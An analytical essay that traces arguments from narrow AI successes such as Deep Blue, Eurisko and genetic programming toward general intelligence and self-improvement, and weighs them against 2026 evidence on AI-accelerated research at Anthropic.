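According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, better algorithms have dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He made this claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article about ways to slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan added that outside estimates of the number of operations had typically been too high. In a discussion of the article, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one participant pointed out that the very strongest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

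Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Chip prices have fallen far more slowly, so most of the drop must come from better models and better ways of running them.

This is hard to reconcile with Moravec's view that hardware sets the pace of AI progress. If two developers with equal computing power can be years apart because one has better algorithms, computer prices alone cannot predict when a new capability will arrive. His figure for the brain also left out the computing needed for learning. A machine of 100 million MIPS would need about 32,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Moravec did foresee that factories would train programs on large computers and copy the results into many small ones, but he suggested that the large computers might have 1,000 times the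 power of the small ones. Finishing the run in three months would take more than 100,000 times the power of the 100-million-MIPS machine.

Other evidence is more favorable to Moravec. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation, which trains neural networks by working backwards from their errors, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train language models with many billions of adjustable connections. They have improved the method and the networks, but an algorithm that was already old in 1998 worked far better on larger computers. Moravec had predicted something like this when he wrote that seeds "long ago alleged barren" were sprouting.

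Better algorithms can also depend on better hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in a small training run and much more in a large one. In his invented example, a new design saves about 10 percent of the computation in a training run of 10^20 operations, but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers with small computers might have tried such an idea and dropped it. Some of the progress that Kaplan attributes to algorithms would therefore have been impossible without the growth in computing power.

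Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Labour includes work done by AI, and computing is the total a company uses for research. Hanson had asked Moravec for this kind of formula. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not depend on them.

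Under this formula, giving all the machines to 1 percent of the researchers would slow progress to about 8 percent of its former rate, so Hanson's proposal would fail even without a political reaction. Ten times as much computing with the same staff would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. Moravec had made a similar point to Hanson in 1998. He imagined Microsoft giving its researchers far more computing power and expected their work to speed up, "even if not in proportion to the power increase".

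## Arguments meant to lead from a narrow success to general intelligence

A chess machine, a program that designed toy fleets, a list of evolved circuits and a chart of computer prices are not examples of general intelligence. Anyone who used them to argue that general intelligence was near needed a further premise. Writers around 2000 relied on four:

- A method that succeeds in one domain will succeed in others, given enough computing power. Koza came close to this when he wrote that virtually all AI problems amount to a search for a program.
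- Hardware is the main obstacle, so computer prices reveal roughly when general AI will arrive. This was Moravec's view.
- Self-improvement compounds, because a program that becomes more intelligent also becomes better at improving itself. Yudkowsky's plans for a seed AI depended on this.
- People who correctly forecast when a machine would win at chess will be right about general intelligence too. Searle thought Kurzweil wanted his readers to reason this way.

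On 24 November 1999, Yudkowsky explained how a seed AI's gains in intelligence would compound. The AI would understand and rewrite its own source code, using each gain for the next redesign, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build nanotechnology. Somebody had already tried a simple version of this, and members of the Extropians list had discussed its failure that September.

### Mike Perry's doctor and patient

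*Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999) described a 1984 doctoral project in which Perry hoped to write a program whose intelligence would grow exponentially. He started with two copies of the same program, which Finney called the doctor and the patient. The doctor altered the patient's heuristics and gave it a fixed time to work on a test problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The patient's score helped the doctor decide what to alter next. Eventually, a copy of the improved patient replaced the doctor, and in theory it would be better at improving patients.

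The new doctor did find a few more improvements. After two or three rounds, however, it could find no others, and the process stopped.

Finney suggested two reasons. The program may have reached a local optimum, a design that no available change improves even though a very different design would be better. It also grew more complicated as it grew smarter, so each version had a harder program to improve. Finney defined "intelligence gain" as how much smarter a change makes the program, divided by how much more complicated it makes it. A change that makes the program 50 percent smarter and 25 percent more complicated has a gain of 2, while one that makes it 10 percent smarter and 20 percent more complicated has a gain of 0.5.

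If each improvement equals the previous one multiplied by the gain, the improvements grow only when the gain is above 1. With a gain of 0.5, a first improvement of 10 percent is followed by improvements of 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, and the total never gets much above 20 percent. With a gain of 2, the improvements are 10, 20 and 40 percent, and they keep growing. Finney saw no reason to expect the gain to stay the same as a program became more intelligent. The program could improve quickly for a while and then slow down when the gain fell below 1.

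He warned against concluding that self-improvement can never work, since Perry had deliberately made the starting program simple. Perry hoped to resume the project because computers had become much more powerful.

### Yudkowsky's post of 5 September 1999

Yudkowsky replied the same day that Finney's explanations were far too general and complex for the failure of what was probably a simple program, which he nicknamed "Docpat". He explained its failure in the same way as Eurisko's. Each program had a limited set of heuristics, which applied to a limited set of problems and could make a limited set of improvements. Once the heuristics had made those improvements, the new heuristics might work faster, but "they can't improve in qualitatively new ways". He thought Docpat's results were less impressive because it was even less sophisticated than Eurisko.

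He added that a self-optimising compiler is a long way from a seed AI. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. One that can make programs faster can also make itself faster, but it will then just produce the same translations in less time.

The post names three of the problem's most important aspects: circularity, scalability and generality.

Yudkowsky wrote that Deep Blue was scalable because more speed qualitatively changed "the kind of thought that was taking place", as well as producing results sooner. More speed would only have given Docpat the same results sooner, so Perry's hope of succeeding with faster computers looks misplaced. Yudkowsky's use of "thought" is odd, since four days earlier he had denied that Deep Blue's feat could be compared to cognition. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that a faster Deep Blue chose better moves.

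On circularity, he wrote that the part of Docpat or Eurisko doing the optimising was too similar to the part it was optimising, and that both were too simple. His planned design, Elisson, consisted of specialised components called "domdules". The whole intelligence would optimise one domdule at a time, which would partly avoid the problem because a single domdule would work very differently from the whole.

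The heuristics of both programs also lacked generality. People have intuitions about causes, similarities and goals that they apply to anything from mathematics to car repair. Elisson would have several components rich enough to support such thoughts. Yudkowsky stressed that this requires a lot of special-purpose code, because a program needs a large stock of intuitions to find an analogy for almost any process it encounters.

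Yudkowsky's explanation of why the programs stalled fits Lenat's records, since Eurisko's best heuristics made its search faster but did not find more good heuristics. His remedy is harder to assess because Elisson was only a design. Two days later, he also dismissed the worry about local optima, writing that a system that could not recognise one and think its way out probably could not understand its own design. Finney had asked how any mind could find designs beyond its own imagination. Yudkowsky's reply does not fully answer him, because a program may know that it is stuck and still not know what to try next.

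### Deep Blue, Eurisko and genetic programming compared

Yudkowsky's post says nothing about genetic programming and applies only scalability to Deep Blue. The table applies all three aspects to all three examples.

| Example | Circularity | Scalability | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | It did not improve itself; engineers adjusted it between games | Yes: a deeper search found better moves | Chess only |
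| Eurisko | Heuristics rewrote similar heuristics, but changes to the control loops always caused bugs | Unclear: Yudkowsky had called it scalable in June, but his account of why it stalled implies a limit | Several fields, each of which people had to describe to it |
| Genetic programming | Koza's method of breeding programs stayed fixed while the programs evolved | Partly: faster machines took on harder problems but did not always produce more results | Many fields of design, with parts and a test that people chose for each problem |

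None of the three did well on every criterion. Deep Blue got better with more computing power but only played chess. Eurisko worked on mathematics, wargames and chips, but needed Lenat to steer it. Citing Deep Blue as evidence of scalability and Eurisko as evidence of breadth does not show that one program could have both.

The two were also hard to combine. Deep Blue could use any amount of computing because the rules of chess settle who has won. Eurisko often had no such test, so Lenat had to judge whether a new idea was interesting, and extra computing would have given him more ideas to judge.

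In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the engineer J. Storrs Hall described a similar divide throughout the history of machine learning, between programs that learned from experience but only within a predefined area, and general programs that "learned" only when people programmed them. Many researchers had come to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". One of their arguments was that a learner needs built-in assumptions about which answers are likely. Stronger assumptions let it learn faster, but about fewer things.

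Hall objected that, by the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. He also pointed out that scientific knowledge seems able to keep growing indefinitely although every scientist has limits, and that a machine with human-level intelligence could emulate a scientific community. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unlimited improvement is impossible. It gives much less support to forecasts for the near future, because the comparison with science starts with human-level minds, and the forecasters still had to explain how machines would reach that level.

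### Voss on the price of generality

Peter Voss, who was developing a general AI system at his company Adaptive A.I., argued that specialised success might even lead researchers away from general intelligence. In *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), he defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything in principle, and wrote that this ability comes at "a hefty efficiency price". He argued that, all other things being equal, Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if IBM had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases.

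Deep Blue's 480 chips could analyse chess positions extremely quickly because Hsu had designed them to do nothing else. The victory therefore depended partly on giving up generality, and a programmer who continued in the same direction would have built a better chess machine.

The trade-off holds only for a fixed budget, as Voss acknowledged with the phrase "all other things being equal", so a general system with far more computing power may still beat an older specialised one. General AI projects could also use his argument to excuse unimpressive results, because a young general system would lose to specialised programs at almost everything. Voss therefore advised developers not to get sidetracked into matching specialised programs, but he admitted that nobody had agreed on how to measure low-level general intelligence. Without such a measure, outsiders could hardly tell a promising general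 system from a poor one.

Voss judged a system by its ability to acquire skills, not by how many it had. When people carefully select and format a program's data, he wrote, the extra intelligence "resides in the human, not the software". This applies to the 146 concepts that Lenat entered for the fleet game and to Koza's fitness tests. Voss also thought artificial evolution was a poor route to general intelligence because no known function measures it on a single scale, so a programmer would not know what to select for.

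### What *Levels of Organization* found missing

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) developed his remarks about richness into a theory. He compared the mind's parts to organs. A heart does not serve any one particular task, but the whole body stops working without it. In his view, general intelligence likewise needs many specialised parts that depend on one another.

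He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that all of intelligence would follow from one simple principle, such as deduction or parallel processing. Researchers tested each new principle and discarded it when it fell short. He thought this was why they had treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis and almost never reused its ideas, even to tune other programs. They did keep reusing search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms, which work without any supporting system. He granted that neural networks and evolutionary methods could be trained on many kinds of problem, but insisted that "Genericity is not the same as generality." People can apply a generic method to a thousand problems and still produce only a separate narrow program for each.

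His theory has five levels: code, sensory systems such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He thought AI's most damaging mistake was to imitate a high level without building the levels beneath it. For example, a program might store "hamburger" as a label linked to other labels, with nothing connecting those labels to an actual hamburger.

To illustrate this, he imagined researchers who want a machine to add but do not know how addition works. They enter facts one by one, for example that twenty-one plus sixteen is thirty-seven. A complete table for the numbers a 32-bit processor can handle would need eighteen billion billion entries. In the story, "hopeful futurists" say that earlier attempts at Artificial Addition failed because computers were too slow. He admitted that the comparison was partly unfair and could not prove that real AI researchers had made the same mistake.

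Yudkowsky's theory also covered Deep Blue. People have no evolved sense for chess, so they work through positions by abstract thought. A specialised program can handle chess at a lower level, as the visual system handles images, but Yudkowsky expected its method to be very different from the human one and useless outside the game.

By 2002 he had also said that compounding could not produce general intelligence from nothing. He called recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps to make the next, "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Programmers would first have to build a system with some general intelligence, then do most of the improving themselves for a long time. He conceded that evolution had produced general intelligence without an intelligent starting point. On his account, the hardest part of the work came before self-improvement could help much,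 and Eurisko gave little indication of how long that part would take.

### The method that did spread to other domains

Developers made the broadly capable systems of the 2020s by training large neural networks, mostly on text. These systems did not grow out of chess search, self-editing heuristics or genetic programming. Kaplan divides the training into two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how well it can compress the information in that text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding good results, to teach the model to solve science problems, write code and work as an assistant.

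Training a network to predict text does not require new parts and a new test for each problem, as Koza's method did, because the test is the same whether the text is about law, cookery or chess. A single network trained on writing about nearly every subject can acquire skills in many of them.

So one method did spread across domains, as the advocates' premise requires, but it was not one they had cited as evidence. Its spread also took human work. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list four major advances that each combined new training data with a new method. These include image recognition with a large collection of labelled pictures, and language models trained on text from the web. Each took human researchers a lot of effort, with many dead ends.

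These systems count against part of Yudkowsky's theory. Developers used a fairly simple training rule, which is close to what he had called physics envy, instead of designing separate levels for concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He could reply that the trained network is enormously complicated even if the rule is simple. He had also written that neural networks could learn to solve any problem if the path to the solution was gradual enough for the available computing power. But he had expected people to design the complexity, and training supplied much of it.

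The researchers in "Artificial Addition" can either keep entering facts or discover how addition works. The story leaves out a third option, a learning program that infers the procedure from examples. Such learning may take a great deal of computing, so the hopeful futurists were not entirely wrong.

Voss also misjudged backpropagation when he complained of the "overwhelming focus" on it. His point about efficiency was more accurate, because developers needed very large networks and budgets to achieve generality.

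### Whether hardware was the main obstacle

Advocates of general AI disagreed about hardware. Voss thought the technology of 2002 was adequate and reported that his prototype ran on an ordinary PC with a 2-gigahertz processor. By Moravec's estimate, such a machine had less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power of a brain. At one operation per clock tick, it would take about 1.6 billion years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the scale of the largest recent ones. A much better algorithm might need far fewer operations, but nobody has found one that would produce a comparable system on Voss's PC.

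Moravec was therefore right that AI programs needed far more computing power, and his moderate hardware forecast was close. But the date when machines matched his figure for the brain did not determine when they became broadly capable, because the amount of computing needed for a given ability falls too quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the computing needed for a fixed level of ability halves in under five months, while a doubling under Moore's law takes two years.

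Yudkowsky better predicted how projects would get their hardware. In 2002 he wrote that an AI project need not wait for Moore's law, since an important result might attract enough money to buy hundreds of times as much computing power. Companies later spent far more on AI computers than Moravec had thought likely.

### Self-improvement in 2026

Weston and Foerster distinguish several things called self-improvement. In ordinary training, a model changes only its own adjustable numbers. Some models also learn from data, tasks or scores they generate themselves, and developers of leading models now use such techniques routinely. Other systems change algorithms or code, and Weston and Foerster put AlphaEvolve in this group. A system that designs successively more capable versions of itself, as a seed AI would, was still "theoretical" in December 2025. Weston and Foerster recommend that people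 and AI do research together, because they think this would be faster and safer than trying to remove people from the process.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software as of May, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also described a standard exercise in which Claude had to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. The best Claude model of May 2025 made the code about three times as fast, and the best of April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

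Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open research problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weakest and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 total hours of work and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

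Claude was less impressive at judging what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the April model's suggestion in 64 percent of cases. When the researcher's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. These comparisons may be biased because Claude graded Claude's suggestions, but they support Anthropic's statement that people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends.

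*Levels of Organization* describes four stages of relative improvement. In the third, the AI does a significant part of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. In the fourth, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. Anthropic's account fits the third stage best, with some signs of the fourth. Yudkowsky had also predicted that an AI might beat people at programming before it equalled them in general intelligence. He expected this to require a specially designed sense for code, but Claude acquired much of its skill through training instead.

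Faster programming does not speed up AI development by the same amount. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the rise in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The gains shrink partly because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a job and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job is only 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review had become a bottleneck.

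METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the previous rate on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the reasoning.

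*My picture of the present in AI* gives a lower estimate, in which AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, experiments also need computers, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

Even a doubling would not show that self-improvement compounds, because good tools can double a team's speed once without making the next doubling any easier. Testing whether the gain stays above 1, in Finney's terms, would take measurements over several generations of models, each built with help from the one before. Evidence that AI is progressing faster is not enough either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributes it to reasoning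 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Weston and Foerster count the method behind these models among the advances that took human researchers so much effort.

Expectations for the next few years differ widely. Anthropic wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet", but warned that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. *RSI Is the New AGI* collects more sceptical reactions, including one from Matthew Barnett, co-founder of an AI company, who pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks". But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

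People may also stay involved by choice. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that, given how uncertain researchers are about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), they "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If companies follow this advice, human involvement will become a poorer guide to what the models could do alone.

### Forecasters who were right about chess

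Kurzweil's forecast for chess was impressive, but many people had guessed a date, and one of them was likely to come close by luck. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, for example, had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

Skill at forecasting chess also doesn't necessarily carry over to other subjects. Kurzweil extended a trend for the price of computing too, and he was far too optimistic, judging by his own figure for the brain. His success with chess is therefore a weak reason to trust him about general intelligence, for which there was no trend to extend.

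Forecasters could also change their assumptions without learning anything new about the brain. In *After Life* (1989), Moravec started from the same estimate for the retina that he used in 1998. He wrote that the brain had about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, and he multiplied the retina figure by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. His 1998 paper scaled by volume alone, so his estimate rose tenfold.

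A wrong forecast about chess was also a poor guide to a person's judgement. McDermott misjudged when computers would challenge the best players, but he gave one of the soundest reasons for doubting that Deep Blue was intelligent.
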